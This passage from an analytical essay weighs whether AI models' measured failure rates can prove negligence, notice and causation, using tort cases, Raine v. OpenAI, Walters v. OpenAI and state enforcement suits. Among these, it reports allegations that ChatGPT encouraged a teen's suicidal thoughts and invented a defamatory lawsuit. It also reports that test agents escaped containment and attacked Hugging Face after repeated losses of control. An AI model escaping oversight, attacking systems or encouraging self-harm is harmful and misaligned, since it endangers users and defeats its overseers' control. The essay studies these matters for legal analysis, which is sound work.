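Ross's other example is the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had developed a malignant bladder tumor, which she blamed on diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, all from the same formula. A generation later, neither Sindell nor the companies could tell which company had made her mother's pills, and the trial court dismissed her claim.

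The Supreme Court of California revived Sindell's lawsuit by four votes to three. The majority started from Summers v. Tice, in which two hunters had carelessly fired toward the claimant and one had hit him in the eye. Both hunters were liable unless one could clear himself. That rule didn't quite fit, because Sindell had sued only a few of the 200 companies, and the one that made the pills might not have been among them. So the majority used a company's share of DES sales to measure the likelihood that it had made the pills. If a claimant sues the makers of a "substantial" share of the market, each pays a portion of the damages equal to its own market share, unless it can show that it could not have made the pills. One company had already avoided liability by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born.

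The dissenting justices objected that a company might have to pay for an injury it very probably did not cause. A company with 10% of the market pays 10% of the damages, even though there is a 90% chance that the pills came from another company. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused.

The dissent's objection is also a problem for probabilists. If a claimant has to show that a particular company was more likely than not the source, a company with 10% of the market should pay nothing, and in a market where no company has more than half the sales, every claimant loses. Sindell is therefore good evidence that a court may rely on a bare statistic, but the majority charged each company in proportion to the probability that it was responsible instead of applying the 50% threshold to each one.

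In the worked example, model A wrote 4,000 of the 5,000 harmful texts. If the damages in the unattributed case were $100,000, model A's developer would pay $80,000 and the other developers would pay $20,000 between them. Over all 5,000 injuries, model A's developer would pay the equivalent of 4,000 awards. If the developer halved model A's failure rate, the model would cause 2,000 injuries and the developer would pay for that many. Dividing damages this way largely solves the problem raised in the previous section, where the developer of the most widely used model also had to pay for its competitors' failures.

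However, dividing the damages makes each developer's total correct but charges the wrong developer more in individual cases. Suppose there is only one other developer, and an 80% chance that model A wrote the text. When model A wrote it, the other developer wrongly pays 20% of the damages, and when the other model wrote it, model A's developer wrongly pays 80%. On average, the wrong developer pays (0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 80%), or 32% of the damages. If model A's developer always paid everything, the average would be only 20%, but the other developer would never pay for its failures.

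Courts would also have to adapt the rule by multiplying each model's usage by its failure rate. DES pills were identical, so a company's sales were a fair guide to the harm it had done. In the example, Model A handled 80,000 of the 90,000 requests, or 89%, but wrote only 80% of the harmful texts because it failed less often. An award based on usage alone would overcharge its developer. Test results would therefore help courts decide how much each developer owes.

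They would not establish whether any developer was at fault. Sindell accused all the companies of failing to test DES properly and to warn of its dangers, and she still had to prove that failure under the market-share rule. The rule is also easier to justify when every possible source has been careless. If model A's developer took reasonable care and a competitor didn't, charging model A's developer 80% of the damages would be hard to defend.

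### Combined statistics and DNA matches

Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, tries to show that hostility to statistics becomes implausible as they accumulate. He starts with a version of Blue Bus in which the Blue Company runs 75% of the buses and the Red Company runs the rest. Investigators then find tire marks from a brand fitted to 90% of the Blue Company's buses and 5% of the Red Company's. They also find a hubcap of a type used on 96% of the Blue Company's buses and 2% of the Red Company's. Ross assumes no known correlation between the tires and the hubcaps. If they are independent, the odds that the bus was blue are:

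(75/25) × (90/5) × (96/2) = 3 × 18 × 48 = 2,592 to 1

That is a probability of about 99.96%. Each piece of evidence is still a frequency in a group of buses, but it's hard to believe that the pedestrian should lose. Ross argues that the usual theories can't explain why. Many of them compare bare statistics to the odds on a lottery ticket, whose owner can't know that it will lose, however long those odds are. Splitting one huge lottery into several small ones doesn't seem to change that, so splitting the evidence against the Blue Company shouldn't either.

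One reply to Ross is that the tire marks and the hubcap, unlike market share, are more than bare statistics. The bus that hit the pedestrian left them behind, so they have the causal connection Thomson looks for. Ross says the evidence fails the sensitivity test because it would have been the same if a Red bus had caused the accident. That is true of the market share, but only one Red bus in 20 could have left those tire marks. Given the example's numbers, this reply seems right to me, so Ross's case mainly shows how much a trace from the event can add to market-share evidence.

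Ross suspects that combined statistics seem stronger than they should because jurors tend to build stories from evidence, and a bus that skids and loses a hubcap makes a better story than a percentage. But an eyewitness also provides a good story, so the same bias could explain why people prefer a fallible witness to an equally reliable market share. If so, the intuition behind the original Blue Bus case is also suspect.

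The issue also arises with DNA evidence in criminal courts, where the standard of proof is much higher. In a "cold hit", investigators find a suspect by searching a database of DNA profiles, and the match may be almost the only evidence. Some American appeals courts have ruled that this can be enough to convict. In Missouri v. Abdelmalik, the court said that a match could support a conviction if the likelihood that the DNA came from someone else was one in one quintillion and casual contact couldn't explain how it got there. Krauss sees this as a serious problem for philosophers who think that no statistic, however extreme, could justify convicting one of the prisoners in the yard.

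The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the prosecutor's fallacy as confusing the chance that an unrelated person would match with the chance that the suspect is innocent. Suppose one unrelated person in ten million would match, and a million people besides the suspect could equally well have left the sample. The expected number of chance matches among them is 0.1, so the probability that the suspect left it is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. If ten million other people could have left it, the probability falls to 50%.

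Enoch and Fisher accept DNA evidence but reject bare statistics. As Krauss explains, they think a court infers that the suspect left the sample because that is the best explanation of the match. If someone else had left it, the suspect's profile would almost certainly not have matched. The same isn't true of the 80% share in the unattributed case. DNA convictions therefore don't show that market share should be enough, though they are a problem for Smith's normic account, which he concedes would block a conviction based only on a cold hit.

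### Where courts already accept statistical proof

Krauss also argues that philosophers exaggerate how often courts reject statistics. Besides DNA matches and market-share liability, he cites employment discrimination, antitrust and securities cases, and lawsuits over toxic substances. In the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, the court worried that requiring evidence about each individual could let companies escape liability even if they had almost certainly injured thousands of people. In Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo (2016), workers at a meat plant sued over unpaid time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. The U.S. Supreme Court let them use average times from a sample to show that they had been underpaid. Krauss says courts are most willing to accept such evidence when nothing more specific is available.

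These cases don't all support the same conclusion. In a discrimination case, the pattern of hiring may be what the claimant has to prove, so nobody needs to infer from it why any single decision was made. Tyson Foods is closer to the present question, although Krauss notes that one legal scholar thinks the averages replaced findings about individual workers rather than providing evidence about them. The survey refutes the claim that American courts never rely on statistics alone, but it gives much less support to a general rule that they should do so whenever the figure exceeds 50%.

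Krauss himself notes that such a rule could give plaintiffs more than they are owed. In his version of Gatecrasher, 499 of the 1,000 spectators paid and 501 did not. If tickets cost $1, the organizers are owed $501. But the same evidence applies to every spectator, so the organizers could sue all 1,000 separately and collect $1,000. Krauss suggests that courts could instead award damages in proportion to the probability that a spectator did not pay. The organizers would then collect 50.1 cents from each spectator, or $501 in total, though 499 of those spectators would already have paid for their tickets.

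### The doubled-risk rule

In the recorded case, a claimant who has shown that the developer carelessly left out some safeguards must still show that those safeguards would have prevented this harmful answer. The doubling-of-risk rule in Merrell Dow v. Havner suggests a way to do so. It requires a relative risk above 2, meaning that the rate of disease among exposed people is more than twice the rate among everyone else.

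For an AI model, let p be the failure rate of the version the developer released, and let q be the rate it would have had with reasonable safeguards. Out of N requests, the released model fails on pN and the safer version on qN. If the safeguards only ever prevent failures, they would have prevented (p − q)N of them. As a share of the failures that actually happened, this is:

(p − q)N / pN = (p − q) / p

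The result is above one half exactly when p is more than twice q, so the formula gives the same threshold as the doubled-risk rule. If p is 5% and q is 2%, the relative risk is 2.5 and the safeguards would have prevented (5 − 2)/5, or 60%, of the failures. If q is 3%, the relative risk is about 1.7 and they would have prevented (5 − 3)/5, or 40%. Under the doubled-risk rule, the claimant would prove causation in the first case but not in the second.

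The calculation assumes no confounding, meaning that the safeguards alone account for the difference between p and q. If the safer version had received easier requests, the difference would overstate the safeguards' effect. A tester can avoid this by sending the same prompts to both versions, but the prompts must also be comparable to those in the incident.

Even without confounding, the formula gives only a minimum. Safeguards might make a model fail on some requests that it would otherwise have handled safely, for instance if extra training changed how it interpreted them. Let b be the proportion of all requests on which the safeguards would prevent a failure, and c the proportion on which they would create one. Then q = p − b + c, and the share of the original failures that the safeguards would have prevented is:

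b/p = (p − q)/p + c/p

Because c can't be negative, (p − q)/p is a lower bound on the average probability of causation among the failures. It is exact only if the safeguards never create new failures. Suppose the released model fails on 50 of 1,000 requests and the safer version fails on 30. If the safeguards create no new failures, they prevent 20 of the 50, or 40%. If they create ten new failures, they must prevent 30 of the 50, or 60%, which makes the claimant's case probable rather than improbable even though p and q are the same.

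The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argued in *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000) that an exposure can be the probable cause of a person's disease even when the relative risk is below 2. The probability calculated from the relative risk can be too low, and the rates alone aren't enough to work out by how much. By the same reasoning, a developer can't defeat a claim just by showing that reasonable safeguards would have cut its failure rate by less than half.

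The randomness in a model's answers complicates this further. Suppose the released model fails 5% of the time on every request, purely by chance, and the safer version fails 3% of the time. The safer version would have had a 97% chance of answering the injured person's request safely, but running the released model again would have had a 95% chance. It would be strange to blame the missing safeguards for 97% of the failures when a second attempt without them would have avoided nearly as many. A court might sensibly hold the developer responsible only for the difference between the two rates, two points out of five, which brings the figure back to 40%.

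The formula also gives an average, which may be wrong for any one failure. If p is 5% and q is 2%, the safeguards might stop every failure on medical questions, which make up 60% of all failures, and none of the others. The probability of causation would then be 100% for someone injured by a medical answer and zero for everyone else, although the formula gives 60% for all of them.

A strict threshold makes these errors expensive. Suppose 50 people are injured, and the safeguards create no new failures. When q is 2%, the developer pays all 50, although 20 of them would have received a harmful answer anyway. When q is 3%, it pays nobody, although its carelessness injured 20 people. Awarding each person 60% of their damages in the first case and 40% in the second would make the developer pay the right total. Like market-share liability, a proportional award uses the statistic more accurately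 than an all-or-nothing verdict, but a probability above one half would no longer entitle the claimant to full compensation.

A claimant who relies on several statistics may face what philosophers call the difficulty about conjunction. Suppose no log records which model produced the text, model A produces 80% of such texts, and reasonable safeguards would have prevented 60% of its failures. Each figure is above one half. If the two are independent, however, the probability that model A produced the text and that the safeguards would have stopped it is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, even before the court considers whether the developer was careless. Courts generally apply the more-likely-than-not standard to each element separately, so the claimant could still win. But a probabilist can't defend that verdict on the ground that the whole claim is more likely true than not.

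## The view that rates show fault in the decision to release a model

Some people look for fault in the decision to release a model rather than in the answer that injured someone. The developer makes that decision before the public has used the model, and it affects every conversation people later have with the model. If the release was careless because the model would fail too often, the failure rate is direct evidence of the carelessness, since the decision covered all the answers the model would give. The same reasoning applies to a developer that keeps a model on the market after learning how often it fails.

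In the recorded case, the claimant would argue that the developer was already at fault when it released a model it knew would answer 5% of such requests harmfully. This approach fits the unattributed case less well, because a court has to know who made the model before it can examine the decision to release it.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test of whether a company should have taken a precaution comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals court decision about a barge called the Anna C. Men from a tug were adjusting lines in New York Harbor when a row of barges broke loose. The Anna C drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in its hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, the employee in charge of the barge, had been ashore for 21 hours. Learned Hand, who wrote the court's opinion, had to decide whether the owner had been careless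 in leaving the barge unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

A reasonable company would take a $1,000 precaution to remove a 1% chance of a $200,000 loss, because the expected loss is $2,000.

A safeguard on an AI model usually makes failures rarer without ending them, so the formula has to compare two failure rates. Let p be the model's failure rate as released and q its rate with the safeguard, as in the doubled-risk calculation. Let N be the number of relevant requests, h the proportion of harmful answers that lead to an injury, and L the average loss from an injury. Leaving out the safeguard is negligent if:

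B < (p − q) × N × h × L

Suppose the model in the recorded case receives 80,000 relevant requests, and a safeguard would cut its failure rate from 5% to 1%, preventing 3,200 harmful answers. If one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to an injury, and the average loss per injury is $500,000, the safeguard would prevent 3.2 injuries and $1.6 million in losses. The developer should add the safeguard if it costs $400,000, but not if it costs $5 million. That cost includes the value lost if the release is delayed or the safer model refuses harmless questions.

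The failure rate gives only p. If one harmful answer in 100,000 leads to an injury, the safeguard in this example prevents $16,000 in losses, although the model still fails 5% of the time. The claimant also needs usage records for N, evidence about injuries for h and L, and a comparison with a safer version for q.

A claimant also has to choose which precaution to argue for. A claimant who argues that the developer should have added a safeguard only has to show that the safeguard was worth adding. Arguing that the developer should never have released the model requires showing that its failures outweighed everything useful it did, which is much harder for a popular product.

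Courts rarely put numbers into the formula. Judges normally tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors may be unwilling to put a price on a death. But the formula does show which facts a claimant needs, and why a rate can be direct evidence of negligence but not enough to prove it.

### Knowing that some users will be harmed

Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer in any given conversation, and people have a billion conversations with it. The expected number of failures is 1,000. If the failures are independent, the actual number will very probably fall between 940 and 1,060. The developer can be practically certain that the chatbot will give harmful answers, but nobody can say which conversations will contain them.

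The law professor Kenneth Simons analyzes this kind of knowledge in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). American tort law usually treats people who know that their conduct is substantially certain to cause harm as intending it, which is more serious than negligence. If that rule covered statistical knowledge, almost every maker of a widely used product would be an intentional wrongdoer. Simons gives the example of a construction company that can predict from experience that some workers will die on a large project even if it takes extensive precautions. He argues that the company is ordinarily much less culpable than someone who knows that an act will kill a particular person, and that it may not be at fault at all. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, also limits the rule to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small group in one area.

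One reason for the limit is that statistical knowledge depends on a company's size. If a thousand companies ran the same chatbot and each handled a million conversations, each would expect one failure but have about a 37% chance of having none, so none would know that its chatbot would harm anyone. If they merged, the new company would know to expect about 1,000 failures, although no user would be treated worse than before. Knowing the total therefore doesn't show that the conduct was wrong. A Georgia court rejected a similar argument for fault in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case.

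The size of the company does affect what counts as reasonable care. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to develop and halves the failure rate. The merged company would prevent about 500 failures, at $20,000 each. One of the small companies would prevent half a failure on average, at $20 million per failure. A large developer can therefore be careless for omitting a safeguard that a small one could reasonably skip.

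A company can be negligent without knowing who will be hurt, as long as it could foresee that kind of harm. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned. That argument is stronger against the claim that it should have warned somebody about him than against the claim that it should have designed ChatGPT differently.

### Test results and earlier incidents as notice

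Test results can prove notice if a company had them before it decided, as Ford did in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). A Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel system could not meet a proposed federal standard for impacts at 20 miles per hour, and Ford knew of inexpensive changes that would have made the system safer. The California Court of Appeal upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct.

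Injuries to earlier customers can also give a company notice. Courts generally admit evidence of earlier incidents if the incidents are substantially similar to the one in dispute. They apply that requirement less strictly when the claimant uses the incidents only to prove notice, because even a somewhat different accident can give a company reason to investigate. A complaint can do this even if it later proves mistaken. If 20 people have told a developer that its chatbot gave them dangerous medical advice, the developer has reason to investigate before it knows whether all 20 are right.

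Earlier injuries also suggest that people act on a model's harmful answers, which is the quantity h in the formula, whereas a test shows only that the model produces them. But complaints rarely include how many conversations ended safely, so a court can't calculate a failure rate from them. A claimant has a better case with both kinds of evidence than with either alone, provided that both came before the claimant's injury.

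### The testing allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and gave him practical help. In paragraphs 109 to 114 of their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the law firm Edelson PC, they use OpenAI's own test results to argue that the company concealed a known danger.

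The results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on August 7, 2025. According to the family, GPT-4o scored 100% in the self-harm instructions category when testers asked one harmful question and recorded the answer. In tests with several rounds of conversation, its score fell to 73.5%, a failure rate of 26.5%. The family says that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but evaluated it almost entirely with isolated prompts, creating "the illusion of perfect safety scores".

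Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* confirms that OpenAI published a post about its safeguards on August 26, 2025, the day the family first sued. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The family concludes that OpenAI either discovered the problem before it released GPT-4o or learned of it in the following months, and kept the product on the market anyway.

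The system card supports part of this account. OpenAI describes an older, standard set of tests, on which its recent models score almost perfectly, and a newer set of multi-turn conversations. But the scores are the percentage of answers that an AI judge did not find unsafe, not success rates for "identifying" self-harm instructions, as the family calls them. The newer tests are also harder by design, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 73.5%.

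A more serious gap in the argument is that OpenAI prepared the card for GPT-5's release and ran both sets of tests on GPT-4o for comparison. The two scores therefore don't show how the company tested GPT-4o before releasing it in May 2024. The family acknowledges some uncertainty, writing that the card "suggests" OpenAI relied on single prompts and that it "likely" did so. OpenAI also notes that the scores for models already in use come from their latest versions. The 73.5% may therefore describe a somewhat different version of GPT-4o from the one Adam used, especially since OpenAI had withdrawn one version that spring for being too agreeable.

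Even without the newer tests, a perfect score on single prompts was weak evidence that long conversations were safe. If a model fails on one relevant reply in 1,000, it still has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of a perfect score on 1,000 test prompts. Over 300 such replies, the chance of at least one failure is 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), even if its safety training doesn't degrade. The family alleges that Adam sent more than 300 messages in a single day in his final weeks. Not all of them would have been about self-harm, but a developer could have seen from this arithmetic that its heaviest users faced a greater risk than the test score implied.

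### What a score from August shows about April

OpenAI published the 73.5% score almost four months after Adam's death. It described the harder tests as new and had introduced them with ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025, so probably no one at OpenAI had seen this score in April. The August 26 post shows that the company knew about the general problem before then, but "learned over time" could mean a few weeks or a year.

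The family could look for earlier evidence in OpenAI's files. National Law Review predicts that claimants in these cases will ask for internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An email from early 2025 about failures in long conversations would be much stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew than a score from August.

The August score is more useful for showing what OpenAI should have known. OpenAI didn't need a scientific discovery to test conversations with several rounds. If a reasonable developer would have run such a test before April, the August score is evidence of what it would have found, and OpenAI would be at fault for not testing. This argument depends on GPT-4o having behaved similarly in the spring, which OpenAI could check if it kept the earlier version.

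OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated October 27, raises the same question about timing. It compares the version of GPT-5 in use on August 15 with an update released on October 3. It includes two new tests, one for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one for conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The failure rates below are 100% minus OpenAI's published scores.

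| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |

OpenAI ran the first two tests on the August version retrospectively, because they did not exist when it released that version. The 72.7% therefore can't prove that the company knew the failure rate in August. It may still have known about the problem without having measured it, since it built the new tests around cases that someone must already have noticed its existing models handling badly. OpenAI had also written in the August system card that it was researching emotional dependency and mental distress.

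The October scores are also evidence of how hard it was to make a safer model. Seven weeks after the August version, OpenAI had one that failed about a tenth as often on the mental health test. This suggests that the improvement was feasible, although the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and may have started well before August. Courts often restrict the use of later improvements to prove negligence. None of these scores are for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, so they provide little direct evidence about it.

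All of this evidence is more useful to someone injured later. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports a Lebanese father's account of his 15-year-old son's conversations with ChatGPT before the boy died in April 2026. By then OpenAI had published both sets of scores and its statement about long conversations. The scores might not match the model the boy used, but OpenAI could no longer say that it was unaware of the risk.

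### Knowledge of a specific risk

A failure rate gives notice only of the kind of failure the test measured. A federal court in California made a related point in April 2026, in a case brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his paranoid delusions and contributed to his suicide. OpenAI wanted the court to dismiss or pause the case because it overlapped with a separate state court case about the killing of his mother.

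According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the court refused because claims for failure to warn depend on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could worsen a user's suicidal thoughts without knowing that it could contribute to violence against somebody else. The court decided only that the federal case could go ahead, and did not rule on what OpenAI knew or whether it was at fault.

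If other courts adopt this reasoning, a single overall failure rate will be poor evidence of notice. A model that fails on 5% of all harmful requests might have a failure rate near zero for weapons and a much higher one for delusions. The claimant would need the rate for the relevant category, which the company might not have measured. Soelberg died on August 5, 2025, two days before OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card and more than two months before it published results from a test for delusions. His estate would therefore have to rely on earlier internal records or argue that OpenAI should have tested for delusions sooner.

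### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The Raine case is now part of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, a group of twelve lawsuits from around California. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted a petition to coordinate them in February 2026. OpenAI supported the petition, while Adam's father and a bank suing in another of the cases opposed it. The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the cases involved the same version of the same product. If that is right, the claimants can share the cost of obtaining OpenAI's test records, and an early case may help prove notice in a later one.

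The number of cases has grown quickly. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen, that lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could take years. In August, the court approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

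By December 1 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from product liability law. The families' negligence claims don't depend on that classification in the same way, so evidence about the decision to release GPT-4o could still matter even if OpenAI wins that argument.

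### Suits by California and Florida

State governments can use failure counts without tying them to one person's injury. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a condition that endangers the public. The case concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, rather than harmful answers to users. California alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards.

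To show that this was not an isolated incident, California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it does not give the number of tests. Eighty losses of control in 8,000 tests would be a rate of 1%, while 80 in 80 million would be one in a million. The number of tests matters more for deciding how much the company should have spent on prevention than for establishing notice, because after several escapes a company has reason to think that its containment is inadequate. The dates also matter, since only incidents before July could have warned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. California separately alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack.

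California is asking the court to order OpenAI to fix an ongoing danger, so incidents after July are also relevant. The state doesn't have to prove that better testing would have prevented a particular person's injury. The view that fault lies in a company's general conduct is therefore easier to apply in a public enforcement case than in a suit for compensation.

Florida uses a failure rate differently. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses OpenAI of deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance, and alleges that the company knew ChatGPT was dangerous. To show that ChatGPT is less reliable than OpenAI's advertising implies, it cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. A claim of reliability is about general performance, so a general error rate is suitable evidence against it. But this study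 covered several chatbots, and its figure is better evidence of deceptive advertising than of a dangerous release, because mistakes about the news don't show how often ChatGPT endangers anyone.

### Whether a careful decision would have prevented the injury

The main objection to locating fault in the release is that a careless decision does not prove specific causation. Even *Carroll Towing* treated carelessness and causation as separate questions. The court distinguished the collision damage from the loss caused by the sinking, because a bargee on board could have called for help and the tugs could have kept the barge afloat. The owner's carelessness mattered to the part of the loss that a bargee would have prevented.

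The Pinto case shows how a claimant can sometimes answer this objection. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the fuel tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour, and the car that hit the Pinto was traveling at 28 to 37. The jury could therefore compare the safer design with the actual crash. Chatbot conversations have no measure like speed that a court could use to judge whether a safeguard that worked in the test would also have worked in the incident.

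OpenAI's published scores illustrate the difficulty. GPT-4o's failure rate for self-harm instructions was 26.5%, by the family's account. If the tests are comparable and a careful developer would have released a model with the 11.0% failure rate of GPT-5's October version, the doubled-risk formula gives a (26.5 − 11.0)/26.5, or 58%, chance that the safer model would have prevented a given failure. If the standard is instead the August version, at 19.5%, the chance is only 26%. Whether the claimant passes 50% therefore depends on which version is the standard, and neither existed when Adam died.

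A claimant could avoid this calculation by arguing that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4o at all, since the model could not then have given Adam any answer. Compared with arguing for a narrower precaution, this makes causation easier to prove but carelessness harder, because the claimant has to weigh the model's harms against all its benefits. OpenAI could also reply that Adam would have used an older model, which might have failed in the same way.

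The Raine family's law firm, Edelson PC, also alleges that five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse discussions of self-harm with instructions to keep the conversation going. If true, this could explain why ChatGPT continued these conversations with Adam, which a failure rate cannot do. The family would still have to show that the model would have followed the old rule with Adam, and that a refusal would have changed what he did.

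## The view that a known failure rate is not fault

A developer can admit that it knew its model's failure rate and still deny that it was at fault. No company has built a general-purpose model that never gives a harmful answer, and every company that tests its models knows this. If that knowledge made a company negligent, every developer would be negligent from the day it released a model, however careful it had been.

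As in the previous sections, p is the released model's failure rate and q is the rate it would have had with reasonable safeguards. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution and cuts p from 5% to 0.5%, so that p equals q. Out of 80,000 relevant requests, the model still answers about 400 harmfully, and the developer knew to expect roughly that many. A rule that treated this knowledge as fault would in effect impose strict liability, because the developer would have to pay for every injury those answers caused.

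The argument is sound, but it shows only that q is above zero. A claimant can accept this and still say that p was higher than q.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2025, a Georgia court accepted the developer's argument in Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case. ChatGPT's error was a hallucination, a falsehood the model made up, rather than a refusal failure. But the claimant relied on what OpenAI knew about its model's errors, much as someone injured by a harmful answer might.

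On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarized the passages he pasted in, but when he gave it a link to the full complaint, it invented a summary, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). ChatGPT told Riehl that the foundation's founder was suing the radio host Mark Walters for embezzling the foundation's money while serving as its treasurer and chief financial officer, and it supplied the text of a complaint, according to Walters's *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). No such lawsuit existed, and Walters had never held either job.

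The court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when there is no real factual dispute. It gave three grounds, which the media law blog Inforrm (2026) notes were independent of one another.

The first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had told him that it could not open links and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the real lawsuit began. He also knew from experience that it sometimes produced fiction. The second ground was that Walters could not prove fault under either negligence or the stricter standard of actual malice. The third was that Walters could not recover any damages. He conceded that he suffered no actual loss, and he never asked for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages.

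### Knowledge of errors as negligence

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew ChatGPT made up facts and kept it online. He cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth did. Altman had also predicted that bringing hallucinations under much better control would take about two years.

The court replied that no case makes a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake" (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog). The court said such a rule would be strict liability, because a developer could not operate a large language model at all without being liable for its errors, "no matter the care it took". Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI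 had shown that it worked to reduce hallucinations and repeatedly warned users about them.

Under this reasoning, knowing about a failure rate does not by itself establish fault, but a comparison with other models' rates could still be evidence of it. Walters did not state in his brief how often ChatGPT or any other model invented facts. On negligence, he mostly asserted that the question was for the jury. If he had produced tests in which a competitor's model, available at the same time, invented half as many facts about real people, they would have been some evidence of what a careful developer could achieve, which the court found missing.

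### Actual malice

Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite the name, it does not require spite. The U.S. Supreme Court introduced the standard in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) to protect criticism of public officials, and later extended it to public figures. These plaintiffs must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, while a private person can usually win a defamation case by proving negligence. The Georgia court classified Walters as a public figure, partly because his program drew 1.2 million listeners per 15-minute segment.

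Walters argued that reckless disregard means being aware that one is probably spreading false information, and that OpenAI's warnings to users proved this awareness. He compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". The court concluded the opposite, writing that the warnings "negate any possibility" of a jury finding actual malice, according to *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations*.

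Knowing that some answers are false is different from knowing that a particular answer is probably false. If 5% of a model's answers are false, someone who knows nothing else should think any given answer is 95% likely to be true. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

But error rates can be much higher for some tasks. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, cite one study that found fabricated citations in 55% of outputs from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and another in which 86% of the references ChatGPT supplied did not exist. A company that knew of a 55% error rate for one kind of request, and still let its model answer such requests, would know that the next answer was probably wrong. Walters did not make this argument, but it may apply to Riehl's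 request, because a model that can't open a link can only guess what the linked document says.

Walters would also have had to show who at OpenAI had the necessary knowledge. In Sullivan, the New York Times ran an advertisement that its own earlier stories cast doubt on, but the employees who approved the advertisement did not know about those stories. The Supreme Court held that actual malice had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. OpenAI argued that Walters therefore had to identify an employee who wrote, reviewed or knew about the output. Nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answers before users see them, so Musser and colleagues object that this requirement would make actual malice impossible to prove against any AI company. They would look instead at the employees who decide how to design and monitor the model. Even on their approach, a test report that none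 of those employees had seen would prove little.

Someone suing over a physical injury does not have to prove actual malice. In the recorded case, this part of the ruling would matter only if the claimant accused the developer of knowing that the answer would be harmful. A 5% failure rate is poor evidence of such knowledge.

### Limits of the ruling

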